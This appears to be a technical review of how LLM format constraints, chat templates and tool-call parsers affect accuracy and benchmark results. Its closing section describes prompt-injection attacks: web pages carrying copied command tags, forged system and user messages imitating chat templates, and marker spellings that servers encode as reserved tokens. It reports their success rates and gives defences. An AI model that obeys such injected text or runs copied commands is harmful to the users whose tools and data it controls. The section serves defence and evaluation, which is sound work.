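| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
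| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The six models from Qwen3-32B to Nemotron, which have open weights, averaged 61.5% accuracy in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced it. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Most of the loss remained when worked examples or the full schema were added to the prompt.

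Of the four closed models, only GPT-5 nano, an older one, lost accuracy when asked for a format. This is encouraging for developers who use hosted models, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that four small or fast models from three companies are too few to show that closed models in general don't lose accuracy.

The large loss for GPT-5.4 nano under enforcement came from formats other than JSON. The model's maths accuracy fell by 59 points when the decoder enforced XML but rose by 2 points when it enforced JSON. Under XML, the model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the model for structured output in JSON and that this training did not carry over to other formats. Developers who want to enforce an unusual format should probably test it on the exact model first.

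### Whether masking can hurt a correct answer

The earlier result from Nguyen and colleagues, that masking can't make a correct answer less likely if the prompt and reasoning stay the same, follows from a short calculation. Take a correct answer made up of T tokens. At each step t on the way to it, let Z_t be the total probability that the model gives to the tokens the grammar permits. The mask removes everything else and rescales, so

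P(correct, with mask) = P(correct, without mask) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T).

No Z is larger than 1, so the division can only raise the probability or leave it unchanged. For example, suppose a model opens with the required brace 90% of the time and otherwise with prose. After the brace, it writes the correct object 70% of the time and otherwise a valid but wrong one. Without a mask, it gives a correct, readable answer with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%. With a mask, Z_1 is 0.9, so the probability rises to 0.63 / 0.9 = 70%.

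The proof assumes that the grammar permits the correct answer and that some permitted token always has positive probability. It also holds the reasoning before the answer fixed, and counts an answer as wrong if the parser can't extract it, even if a person could. Enforcement helps only if the mask removes at least one token that the model might have written in place of a token in the correct answer.

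Under those assumptions, the claim still holds with step-by-step masking, even in the earlier "aa" and "bb" example. But in the proof, an unreadable output and a readable wrong answer count as equally bad, while a scaffold can detect only the first. In the brace example, the mask also raises the share of valid but wrong objects from 27% to 30%.

The most restrictive assumption is that the reasoning stays fixed. If the model has to reason inside a JSON field, the mask can change the reasoning too, and Nguyen and colleagues concede that the effect on accuracy is then indeterminate.

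Different scoring rules help explain why they measured gains while Lee and colleagues measured a small loss. When an output broke the format, Lee and colleagues still tried to recover the answer, using pattern matching or a language model as judge, so enforcing the format did little to raise scores by making outputs readable. An agent's parser is closer to the stricter rule, because a call it can't parse doesn't run.

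Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models of up to 32 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to join the last letters of four names. They reasoned freely, and a second pass extracted the answer. Enforcing the format in that second pass raised accuracy from 86.8% to 89.9% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 60.7% to 66.1% for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of the benefit came from rules about the content, such as requiring exactly four letters, which gave gains of up to 17.4%. Ordinary code could check the same rule afterwards and request another attempt if the answer broke it, so part of this gain doesn't depend on masking.

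### Valid calls with the wrong arguments

The most worrying result for agents comes from very small models, the kind that run on a phone or laptop. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had Qwen2.5-1.5B turn 200 requests into calendar entries. When the prompt asked for JSON, 91.5% of the outputs were correct. When the decoder enforced the same structure, only 48.0% were correct, though every output was valid in both cases. Of the 104 failures under enforcement, 102 had a wrong duration and no other mistake, and a calendar would have accepted all of them. In one, the user wanted a 30-minute meeting with Leo, and the model wrote a duration of 180 minutes.

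This result is hard to reconcile with the proof. Every output was already valid without the mask, so the mask should have had almost nothing to remove, and the share of correct entries should have stayed near 91.5%. Some other difference between the two runs probably contributed. For example, the engine may have permitted only one order of fields while the validator accepted any order. The prompts or server settings may also have differed. Nearly all the errors were in one field, which also suggests a specific fault more than a general loss of ability. Counting valid calls would not have revealed the problem, so a developer who turns on strict mode should compare the argument values before and after.

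Ray's larger test covered five kinds of short task, from two-step arithmetic to Boolean logic, with three models of under 2 billion parameters.

| | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid output | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct answer, readable or not | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct answer in a usable object | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid output with a wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The share of correct answers fell by almost half, but the share that a program could use barely changed. The kind of failure changed more, because errors that a parser would have caught became valid objects with wrong contents. SmolLM2-1.7B was an exception and became more accurate under enforcement. These models date from 2024 and were near the limit of what they could do, so the results are weak evidence about larger or newer ones.

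### Losing the room to reason

Requiring a format can leave less room for reasoning, even if the schema has a field for it. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of formatted answers were shorter than the same model's free-text answer, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Correct answers became wrong most often when the length changed most, in either direction. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that formatting instructions lead models to shorten their reasoning.

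In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) tested a much more demanding JSON template, with separate fields for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer. To separate the effect of JSON from that of a long prompt, Fan also wrote a detailed prompt that asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose. The test used 100 problems from the hardest level of a competition maths set.

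| Model | Short prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | – | 44.0% |

On the easier GSM8K problems, JSON changed no model's score by more than 4 points.

Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points in this test but none in the tests by Lee and colleagues, whose schema had only two fields. The long template probably explains much of the difference. Fan attributes Haiku's loss largely to answers that hit the token limit, which a scaffold can detect. But GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points with four times the token budget and no truncated answers.

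Fan attributes the losses to a lack of spare capacity: a model near its limits can't reason and format at once. This is plausible, but hard to test. Sonnet and Haiku had almost identical scores in prose and very different losses in JSON, so the prose score doesn't measure spare capacity, and Fan offers no other measure. Fan also reports that Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on a harder competition, AIME. The difference is seven problems out of 133, which is weak evidence that the strongest models lose accuracy too.

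The clearest evidence about the effect of room to reason comes from GPT-4o-mini and function calls. Answering in prose, the model solved 60% of the problems and used 752 tokens. When forced to answer through a function call, it wrote only the arguments, used 328 tokens and solved 10%. When the call was optional, it called the function for only 8 of the 100 problems and solved 57%. Forcing the call removed the written reasoning and most of the accuracy. GPT-4o-mini is a 2024 model that does no hidden thinking before it answers, so models that do may not show the same drop. But a developer who forces a call should check that the model can still reason first.

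### A checklist in place of a function call

Johnson and colleagues removed the function call altogether. In their method, Natural Language Tools, the model goes through a list of tools and writes YES or NO beside each. Suppose a customer of a music venue has forgotten what the assistant said yesterday and wants to know who is playing this weekend. The model should write something like this:

```
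Thinking: They want yesterday's answer and this weekend's acts.
Recap of previous conversation - YES
Website information - NO
Recent social media posts - NO
Available discounts - NO
List of upcoming events - YES
Past Purchases - NO
Talk to a Human - NO
Assessment finished.
```

In the comparison condition, it writes its reasoning and then calls two functions, shown here in simplified JSON:

```
They want yesterday's answer and this weekend's acts.
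{"name": "check_recap_of_previous_conversation", "arguments": "{}"}
{"name": "check_list_of_upcoming_events", "arguments": "{}"}
```

A response counts as correct only if it selects exactly the right tools. Across ten models, the checklist scored 87.5% and function calls scored 69.1%. *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (Somma, Plante and Premji, 2026) repeated the experiment with 14 models and 8,560 trials. The checklist scored 62.3% and function calls scored 47.4%. The checklist's lead was only 1.6 points for GPT-5. Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with function calls. The difference for Gemini was 33.7 points, though its data were incomplete.

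The average gain of 14.9 points depends heavily on a few models. Somma and colleagues set the function-call scores of Mistral 7B and a Qwen model to zero because nearly all their calls produced errors. Those two models account for 627 of the study's 755 function-call errors, and Mistral 7B has no native tool calling. The other 12 models, weighted equally, gain 8.5 points on average. Claude Sonnet 4's function-call score of 18.8% is also suspicious, because the study recorded no errors for it and Johnson and colleagues had measured 85%. Without Sonnet, the remaining 11 models gain 5.3 points on average.

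The two conditions also differ in more than notation. The checklist makes the model decide about every tool, which Johnson and colleagues suggest is one reason it works. With the checklist prompt, the model judges whether a topic has come up or is relevant, whereas the function prompt limits function calls to topics that are "clearly mentioned". A model that followed the function prompt closely could therefore select too few tools and fail. Both prompts include an instruction to think first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of losing room to reason.

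None of the tools takes an argument, so these studies don't test whether a model would write a better search query or file edit in plain language. A checklist would also become long for an agent with hundreds of tools. The checklist approach looks most useful for models with poor or no support for native calls.

### Code inside a JSON string

Returning code in JSON poses a separate problem, because the model has to escape characters such as quotes and newlines as it writes. In August 2024, the developer of aider, an open-source coding agent, compared code returned in JSON with code returned as Markdown text. All four models tested solved fewer Python exercises when they used JSON. Those models are now long out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

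The mechanism hasn't gone away, however. Suppose the program contains this line, in which `\n` tells Python to print a line break:

```
print("Oslo\nrain")
```

Inside a JSON string, the line should become:

```
"print(\"Oslo\\nrain\")"
```

If a model writing Python code inside a JSON string writes `\n` where it needs `\\n`, the JSON is still valid, but decoding the JSON puts a real line break inside a quoted string in the program, and Python rejects it. Enforcing the JSON grammar doesn't prevent this error, because the grammar permits both versions. Enforcement may make things worse if the model forgets to escape a quotation mark. The mark closes the JSON string, the engine then permits only what can follow a closed string, and the scaffold receives a valid call containing a truncated program.

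The chance of at least one error grows with the length of a file, as it does with the number of calls. If each file had 1,000 escapes, each with an independent 0.01% chance of error, about 10% of files would contain at least one mistake.

There is little newer evidence, but the correct code in the calls Ronacher inspected suggests that strong models have become good at escaping. The general studies of formatting don't supply the missing evidence. Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to code or function calls, and Johnson and colleagues expect that coding agents could behave very differently.

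### Reasoning first, formatting second

Models mostly recover accuracy when they finish reasoning before they start formatting, as expected if the main problem is that formatting interferes with reasoning. Lee and colleagues had the model answer freely in one call and reformat the answer in another. Compared with a single formatted answer, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened it in two. Turning on the model's thinking mode gave a larger average gain (9.2 points, compared with 6.8 for the two-call method) but worsened accuracy in 11 combinations.

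A second call seems to do more than undo the format's harm. On the science questions, Qwen3-8B scored 7 points higher with two calls than in free text, so the second call apparently also fixed or clarified some answers.

Fan had models reason in prose and then rewrite the solution as JSON. Haiku rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% for prose alone, and GPT-4o-mini rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, compared with 59.6%. Nguyen and colleagues found more mixed results. On the last-letter task, Qwen3.5-9B scored 77.0% when it reasoned inside JSON and 91.6% when it reasoned freely first, but Qwen3-8B did better inside JSON. Ray also recommends formatting late, but the calendar test provides no evidence for this because a program repackaged the answers from the prompt-only run, so the score had to be the same 91.5%.

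The simplest way to apply this in an agent is to let the model think or write prose before a call and enforce the grammar only once the call begins, which XGrammar-2 supports. If the whole response must be JSON, the reasoning field should come before the answer, and the template should be short. GPT-4o-mini scored 51% when the API required only valid JSON and 34% with Fan's long template.

A separate formatting call roughly doubles the number of tokens, and the second model can change the answer while copying it. When the conversion is mechanical, ordinary code uses less compute and is safer. Many calls don't need a separate formatting step at all. For example, a model that only has to search for the weather in Oslo has little to work out first, so a second call would just make the user wait longer.

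## When a tool call goes missing, is the model or the interface at fault?

Tool-use benchmarks usually count the calls that reach the scaffold, and by then a serving stack has already parsed the model's output. If the parser doesn't recognise a call, the server often reports no error. In the Oslo example, the scaffold might receive this:

```
status: 200
tool_calls: []
content: {"name": "search", "arguments": {"query": "weather Oslo"}}
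```

When a server fails to recognize a model's search call, it can still return status 200, the web's code for a successful request, with an empty list of tool calls. The list would also be empty if the model had not tried to call a tool. The search call remains in the content field, but a benchmark that reads only the list will record that the model chose not to search.

The interface can also damage the model's input, so that the model never writes the call. Even someone who reads the raw output will then probably blame the model. Damaged input was the main problem in the best-documented case of missing calls.

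### Kimi K2 on vLLM

Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, tests tool calling with a set of 4,000 requests. An engineer ran this test on Kimi K2 through vLLM and got far fewer tool calls than Moonshot's own services had returned.

| Service | Valid calls | Calls that failed validation |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 1,286 | 0 |
| Moonshot Turbo | 1,301 | 0 |
| vLLM, first run | 218 | 30 |
| vLLM after the fixes, according to the post's text | 971 | 316 |
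| vLLM after the fixes, according to its table | 1,007 | 318 |

vLLM's account traces the missing calls to three causes. The largest was a missing generation prompt, the piece of text that opens an empty assistant message at the end of the input. A setting called add_generation_prompt adds it. Kimi's code accepted this setting only through a catch-all for extra parameters, and vLLM, for security reasons, passed on only the parameters that the code declared by name. It dropped the setting without an error. The input then stopped right after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering.

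The engineer found this by applying the chat template by hand and sending the result to a lower-level endpoint that doesn't use one. Most failures disappeared. The weights and the server were the same, so the fault had to be in how vLLM built the prompt. The Kimi team fixed it by declaring the parameter by name.

The other two causes were the empty message that vLLM turned into a list and the parser that rejected the identifier "search:2" because it had no full stop. The Kimi team fixed the first by changing the template to handle both text and lists. In the second, the model had departed from its own format. According to the Kimi team, this commonly happens when the conversation contains calls from another system with identifiers like "search:0", which the model copies. Moonshot's service renames such identifiers before they reach the model, and the team advises other hosts to do the same.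 Fixing the two prompt errors also made the bad identifiers rarer. The model, the conversation history and the parser all contributed to the identifier failure, and changing any one of them could have prevented it.

The post doesn't explain why its text and table give different final counts. On either count, the fixes more than quadrupled the number of valid calls, and about three quarters of the calls were valid. The table also reports an "overall success rate" of 99.925%, but this is the share of requests that finished (3,997 out of 4,000). The outcomes in the first run also add up to 3,997, so about a thousand missing calls apparently didn't lower the rate.

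Some of the remaining failures were calls to tools that weren't available in the current request, such as an image generator that appeared earlier in the conversation. Moonshot blocks these with its Enforcer, which uses constrained decoding to limit the model to the tools in the request. Moonshot's zero errors are for K2 with the Enforcer and the renaming step, so they don't show how often K2 would make such errors on its own.

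vLLM had no equivalent then, but this has changed. Li and colleagues reported in May 2026 that vLLM and SGLang had integrated XGrammar-2 for strict tool calling. NVIDIA's *structural tag*, a guide for its own serving software, lists enforcement for Kimi K2 and K3. It also explains that parsers without this support fall back to ordinary, unenforced calling and do not reject the request. A developer who assumes that enforcement is on may therefore not notice that it isn't.

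### What the Kimi Vendor Verifier measures

Moonshot's original test replays recorded conversations on another company's deployment and compares each decision to call a tool with the decision made by Moonshot's own service. It combines precision P, the share of the vendor's calls that match a call by Moonshot, with recall R, the share of Moonshot's calls that the vendor also makes:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

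For the repaired vLLM deployment, precision was 0.820 and recall was 0.852, so F1 was about 0.836. The test separately checks whether the arguments match their schema. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a 2,000-conversation version of the test for the K2 Thinking model, gives 0.73 as a rough pass mark for F1. The mark is presumably this low because a model that samples its output will make some different decisions each time, even on the same server. F1 measures agreement with Moonshot's deployment, so a deployment that made better decisions would lose points.

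With the release of Kimi K2.6, Moonshot published a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users kept reporting odd benchmark scores, and that many of these came from wrong sampling settings. The new verifier therefore starts by checking that the service enforces the required settings, and a vendor must pass this before continuing. It then runs five benchmarks:

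- OCRBench, a five-minute check that image input works at all.
- MMMU Pro, which tests how the service prepares images for the model.
- AIME2025, a set of competition maths problems with long answers, which can expose memory-cache bugs and damage from compressing the weights.
- The tool-call test, with F1 and schema accuracy.
- SWE-Bench, a test of agents on software tasks, which Moonshot has not released as part of the package.

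The whole evaluation took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. A hosting company can afford that, but a developer choosing between hosts would more likely run only the tool-call test. Moonshot competes with the vendors it tests by selling its own access to Kimi, which is a reason to prefer results that others have reproduced.

### A score of 0.00 that became 0.96

The Kimi engineer made several repairs in turn, so the account doesn't show how much each one contributed. Wang and Sang (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*. They served Qwen2.5-Coder-7B through vLLM and tested it on parts of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard benchmark for tool calls.

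vLLM's documentation recommends a parser called Hermes for Qwen2.5 models. Hermes looks for JSON between two tool_call tags. Qwen2.5-Coder tends to write its JSON in a Markdown code block, so Hermes found nothing, and the model scored 0.00 on simple Python calls. Wang and Sang then switched to an adapter made by a vLLM user. Its template shows the model examples of calls between "tools" tags, and its parser looks for those tags. With the same weights and the same test cases, the score rose to 0.96.

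They also tried each half of the adapter alone. The table shows how many of 200 first responses produced a parsed call.

| | Documented template | Adapter's template |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes parser | 0 | 0 |
| Adapter's parser | 0 | 196 |

The new parser alone makes the server search for "tools" tags that the model hasn't learned to write, while the new template alone gives the model examples of a notation that Hermes doesn't parse. A developer debugging one part at a time could therefore try the new parser, see no improvement, put the old one back and wrongly conclude that the old one was fine.

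The adapter's examples might also have made the model better at choosing calls, in which case 0.96 would overstate what it could do before. Wang and Sang tested this by running a more flexible parser, with no access to the answers, on the 100 original responses that had scored 0.00. It recovered calls from 97 of them, and BFCL's checker accepted 92 as correct. The model generated no new text, so the correct calls that account for nearly all of the missing score were already in its original output.

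Hermes itself had no bug. Wang and Sang examined 4,254 distinct first responses from all their experiments and found none that the configured parser should have accepted under its own rules but missed. The template, the model and the parser didn't match. The vLLM guide's advice covered the Qwen2.5 family in general, and a user had reported the problem with the Coder models in January 2026. The experiment therefore shows how large such an error can be, but it didn't measure how often people make it.

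Repairing the interface also left plenty of failures for the model to answer for. On BFCL tasks with several turns, the score rose only from 0.00 to 0.19, although the model's calls now ran in 98 of 100 tasks. On τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for a shop, the adapter raised the number of executed calls from 0 to 636 across 115 tasks. The number of solved tasks went from 7 to 10, which could easily be chance. (The model presumably solved seven without any tools because the right outcome left the shop's records unchanged.)

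Wang and Sang also gave 100 coding problems to five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with a tool for running tests. The server reported zero calls for all five. In the saved text, the number of outputs that looked like calls the server had missed was 0 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, then 4, 21, 36 and 80 as the models got larger. These counts are approximate, because about one in ten flagged outputs was a false alarm, but they are enough to show that the interface missed calls from the largest model, whereas the smallest wrote none.

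A developer who sees no tool calls will often tell the model more firmly to use its tools. When Wang and Sang made the tool mandatory for the smallest model, the server still reported no calls, and the number of solved problems fell from 31 to 15. A more flexible parser could now recover calls from 52 outputs, but it would not have fixed the model either, because all of those calls were to the function the model was supposed to write and none were to the test tool.

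### Training through a broken parser

A parser also affects the attempts a model learns from during reinforcement learning, in which a program scores them and adjusts the model's weights to make successful ones more likely. If the parser misses a call, the model never receives the tool's result.

Wang and Sang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B twice for 150 steps, changing only the parser. The model could run its code against tests before submitting it, and its reward depended on the final program. With the mismatched parser, 8,689 outputs looked like calls, but the tool ran only 10 times. With the right parser, the tool ran 16,844 times. They had to install that parser in verl, the training library, because verl does its own parsing, so fixing the parser in vLLM alone would not fix training.

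The study detected no gain in the model's ability to repair its code after training with thousands of test results. Before training, the model solved 430 of 542 held-out problems. Afterwards it solved 430 with the broken parser and 427 with the repaired one.

That evaluation ran the tests automatically and gave the model the results, so it couldn't show whether training had taught the model to use the tool by itself. In a second evaluation, the model had to make the calls, and the two versions each solved 248 of the 542 problems. But they called the tool on only 50 and 47 problems, which left little room for better tool use to raise the score. The study also had just one training run per parser, and it updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. These results therefore don't show that a broken parser is harmless in training. The study gives firmer evidence that logs of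 tool executions can mislead. Such a log would have shown 10 calls and suggested that the model avoided the tool, when it had apparently tried to call it thousands of times.

### Model errors that the interface can prevent

Wang and Sang gave Llama-3.1-8B coding problems and a single tool, run_tests. On 22 of 100 problems, the model instead called the function it was supposed to write, such as check_password_strength, as if it were a tool. The server read these calls correctly, so the error was the model's.

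A fuller description of the tool had almost no effect, and telling the model to reason first raised the number of wrong calls to 59. Strict mode cut wrong calls from 22 to 0, and the number of solved problems rose from 44 to 61. This is good evidence that enforcement can correct a real weakness in a model, as the Enforcer does for Kimi. However, the test had only one tool, so the model could not choose a wrong one in strict mode.

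Enforcing a tool-call format can also prevent a model from ending its task. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, used a schema to force nine small models to write a tool call. On a single step, every model produced a valid call in all eight trials. When the schema applied at every turn of a longer task, the weaker models never stopped, and one took 869 turns before Tang and Zheng cut it off. The schema gave the models no way to finish, though Tang and Zheng attribute the failure to constrained decoding.

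### Requests that never reach the model

Tang and Zheng's main finding concerns an even earlier failure. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, rejects any request that includes tools if the model's template doesn't support them. The scaffold in the study retried, gave up and saved a generic error message as though the model had written it. An analysis of the saved conversations would then score Phi-3 and Gemma-3 at 0% for tool calls, although neither model had run.

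The outcome depended on the serving stack. llama.cpp, another program for local models, ran the same weights with the same request. vLLM rejected the request by default for both tested models because the operator had not enabled tool calling and chosen a parser. SGLang accepted it but returned the call as ordinary text unless the operator had chosen a parser. When Tang and Zheng enabled tool calling in vLLM with the Hermes parser, a small Qwen2.5-Coder model wrote its call in a Markdown code block, and the parser missed it. Wang and Sang found the same mismatch.

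The rejections are easy to reproduce with the same software version (0.30.8 for Ollama), but the study's success rates are much less reliable because each model had only eight runs. In one condition, the smallest Qwen model produced valid calls in 85% of all its turns, but the average of its per-run rates was 34%, mainly because it kept repeating valid calls in a single run of 41 turns.

### Raw markup in a chat

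Both September studies relied mainly on small, older open models. A July 2026 case involved a newer model, GLM 5.2, in the commercial code editor Cursor. In the Cursor support forum thread *GLM 5.2*, users report that the model's requests to read or search files appeared in the chat as raw markup, after which the agent stopped.

The most useful report, *Built-in GLM 5.2 intermittently prints raw tool-call markup*, describes a request to run one simple terminal command. The same prompt failed on only some attempts. After a failure, the conversation often became unusable, which the user blamed on the markup left in the chat. That explanation would fit with how models tend to copy broken calls from their own history.

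Some users suspected that Cursor was deliberately making GLM worse to promote a rival model. Cursor's staff denied this, attributed the failures to how Cursor parsed the model's calls, and said they had reproduced the problem. The parser is the most likely cause, since the printed calls named real tools and plausible arguments, but it may not explain every report. In *Glm 5.2 bug in cursor ide*, a reply mentions a short period of instability at the model's provider on July 8. One user also described a GLM agent that announced what it would do but wrote no visible call until told to try again. This could be a hidden parsing failure or a model that didn't write the call, and it's impossible to tell which from the chat alone.

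Disputes over whether the model or the interface is at fault seem to be common. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of issue reports about LLM agents, found that users often ask for safeguards in the scaffold, while developers may attribute the problem to the model.

### Checks before blaming the model

An evaluator can rule out most of these interface failures in a sensible order, starting with the cheapest check.

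1. **Did the request run?** The log should keep the server's status code and any failed retries. A refused request or an empty reply needs its own category, because counting it as a decision not to call a tool is how Phi-3 would have got its 0%.

2. **Did the model receive the right prompt?** The final input should include the tool definitions and should end by opening an assistant message. Wang and Sang found that the template for DeepSeek-Coder never inserted the tools at all. The Kimi engineer recommends inspecting the token IDs, since different tokens can look identical as text.

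3. **Can a simple call get through?** A request for the weather in Oslo, with one search tool, should return a call with the right name and readable arguments. Wang and Sang provide a 98-line script for this kind of test. It then repeats the request with a setting that requires a call. That setting may use a different path through the server, so success doesn't prove that ordinary calls work. Failure isn't conclusive either: in *tool_choice*, a user reports that the setting made vLLM crash or hang with GLM 5.2.

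4. **Does the raw output contain a call?** The evaluator should save the complete text and search it for anything that resembles one. If there is a match, the template and parser need testing as a pair. If the text ends in the middle of the model's reasoning, the token limit may be to blame. Wang and Sang had to turn off the thinking mode of Qwen3 models because they used up their tokens before making a call.

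5. **Does another server give the same result?** Sending identical requests to the developer's own service, or to a second serving stack, can reveal faults that the earlier checks missed. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both servers may use the same faulty template.

6. **Does the result hold across runs?** Each run should count equally, so that one long loop can't dominate the average.

If the request ran, the prompt was correct, simple calls got through and the raw output still contains no call, the evaluator has good reason to blame the model. When the evidence is less clear, the safest choice is to leave the score out. *ToolFailBench* (2026) left out the score of a Mistral model that had no successful tool calls, because its parser might have contributed to the failures. Error messages can also mislead, since a valid call can break after parsing. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*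 (2026), 306 of 426 parse errors in shell calls came from changes made on the way to the shell, but the agent received them as errors in its own text.

Even a working interface can favour one model over another. Tang and Zheng compared Llama-3.2-3B with a Qwen model of the same size. When the scaffold sent tools through the server's native channel, Llama averaged 60% valid calls and Qwen 23%. When it described the tools in the prompt and read the calls from text, Llama fell to 44% and Qwen rose to 84%. Eight runs per model are too few for a reliable ranking, but the reversal is large enough to be a problem for leaderboards. Tang and Zheng recommend one fixed interface for standardized model comparisons. For tests of a complete, deployable system, they accept parsers and templates chosen for each model, but want evaluators to report the full configuration. No single interface gave every model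 its highest score in their test, so a tool-call score means little without the server version, template and parser used to produce it.

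## Can text from outside pass as a command or a message boundary?

The templates and parsers that lose a model's real calls can also let in calls that nobody wanted. Suppose the search for the weather in Oslo returns a page written to target AI agents. The page might contain a complete command, including its tags, in the hope that the model will repeat it in its output, where the parser will find it. Or part of the page might look like the end of the tool result and the start of a new message, so that the model takes what follows for a request from the user or the developer. These attacks call for different defences because the first relies on the parser accepting copied text as a real call, while the second relies on the model mistaking where a message came from.

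### Commands that the model copies

A model can repeat a command while doing what the user asked. If the user asks it to translate a page that contains a search tag with a query inside, a faithful translation may include the tag. A scaffold that scans the whole output for tags will then run the search. If the tag is one that runs shell commands, the page's author can use it to run a command on the user's computer.

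This works like the accidental tag collision described earlier, except that an attacker chooses what the tag contains. The model hasn't followed an instruction, so training it to ignore instructions in web pages wouldn't necessarily help.

The answer depends heavily on the notation. Anyone can look up the tags of an open-source scaffold and put them in outside text. In harmony, a call that the model quotes in ordinary tokens doesn't run, as long as the parser reads token IDs. However, the model could in principle read a marker as several ordinary tokens and write it back as the single reserved token, which the parser would accept.

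It's unclear how often scaffolds run copied commands, because attack studies mostly measure whether the model decides to call the attacker's tool. The nearest test is in *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025), a study of forged messages. One version of the attack ends with a claim, placed inside the model's own tool-call markup, that the user wants the attacker's task done and that the agent needs its tools. On AgentDojo, this ending raised the attack's success rate from 29.3% to 44.2% with Kimi K2 and from 20.3% to 36.0% with GLM-4.5, but lowered it from 51.4% to 47.4% with gpt-oss-120b. The markup was in the model's input and held no finished command, so the model still had to write the call itself. Tool-call markup can apparently make a model more likely to act on an injected task, which is a different failure from a parser running a command that the model only quoted.

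Ordinary code can do a lot against copying. The scaffold can escape or remove its own command tags in every tool result before the model reads it. It can also choose random command tags for each session. With four random hexadecimal digits in the tag, there are

16^4 = 65,536

possibilities, so a page with one guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching. With sixteen digits, there are about 1.8 × 10^19, and guessing is hopeless. There seems to be little published testing of random tags against attackers, so the case for them rests mostly on this arithmetic.

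Random tags stop working if the tag leaks. They also don't help when a page contains a plain-English instruction to search, because the model can follow it and write the correct tag itself. Developers can't easily randomise native markup, since the model learned it in training.

### Messages that imitate the chat template

When a tool result contains a forged message, the model can mistake it for a real one and write a well-formed call, so the attack works even if the parser makes no error.

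Chang and colleagues measured how much imitating a model's chat template helps an injection attack. They hid instructions in tool results on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, a benchmark that checks whether an agent calls the attacker's tool after reading one poisoned result. The plain version of the attack was an attention-grabbing sentence followed by the instruction. The template version used the target model's own template to format the sentence as a system message and the instruction as a user message. Averaged over six open models, the plain version succeeded 5.18% of the time on AgentDojo and the template version 32.05%. On InjecAgent, the plain version succeeded 15.13% of the time and the template version 45.90%.

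The averages hide large differences between models. On InjecAgent, the attack's success rate rose from zero to 57.3% with GLM-4.5, but only from 16.5% to 17.7% with Grok-2. Chang and colleagues point out that Grok-2's template has only a light separator between roles. That may explain the small change, since imitating a marker gains little if the marker has little influence on the model.

Forging a whole conversation, in which a fake assistant has already agreed to the attacker's request, raised the average attack success rate on InjecAgent to 52.33%. For one large Qwen3 model on AgentDojo, the forged conversation in plain text succeeded 60.9% of the time, the markup without the conversation 54.8%, and the two together 80.5%. So part of the attack's success comes from a persuasive story, which no template rule would catch.

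The markup itself adds text that looks like a message boundary, and on some servers it also adds real reserved tokens. A developer needs to know which of these matters, because the server can control the tokens without changing the text.

### The same characters as different tokens

A server should encode a web page's imitation of a reserved marker as ordinary text. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, found that vLLM 0.11.0 doesn't work that way by default. If a tool result contains the spelling of a reserved marker, the model receives the real reserved token. This can happen when a server joins all the messages into one string before it runs the tokenizer, which then can't tell which markers came from the template. (Some hosted services reject such strings, and the study doesn't cover them.)

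Qwen3's tokenizer can encode the twelve-character marker that opens a message as either one reserved token or six ordinary ones. Both decode to the same text, so a text log doesn't show which encoding was used. Zhan and colleagues used this to separate the effect of the token from that of the text. In each tool result, they placed the same block of forged text, written to look like the end of the result and the start of a system message. They changed only how the tokenizer encoded the markers.

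Splitting the markers also makes the input longer, by 7 to 33 tokens, and unusual tokenization might affect a model by itself. The control therefore kept the reserved tokens and split ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until the token counts matched. The quantity of interest is

gap = success with reserved markers and added tokens − success with ordinary markers.

The table shows success rates on 400 InjecAgent cases in which the attacker's tool does direct harm.

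| Model | Reserved markers | Reserved, with added tokens | Ordinary markers | No markers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 |

On 400 more cases in which the attacker steals data, the gaps were 0.5, 50.2, 65.5 and 39.3 points, in the same order. Ordinary encoding therefore cut attack success by 39 to 66 points on three of the four model families, while the added tokens changed it by at most 1.7 points. Moving those tokens right next to the markers shrank the gap noticeably only on Llama-3.1, where it stayed above 40 points.

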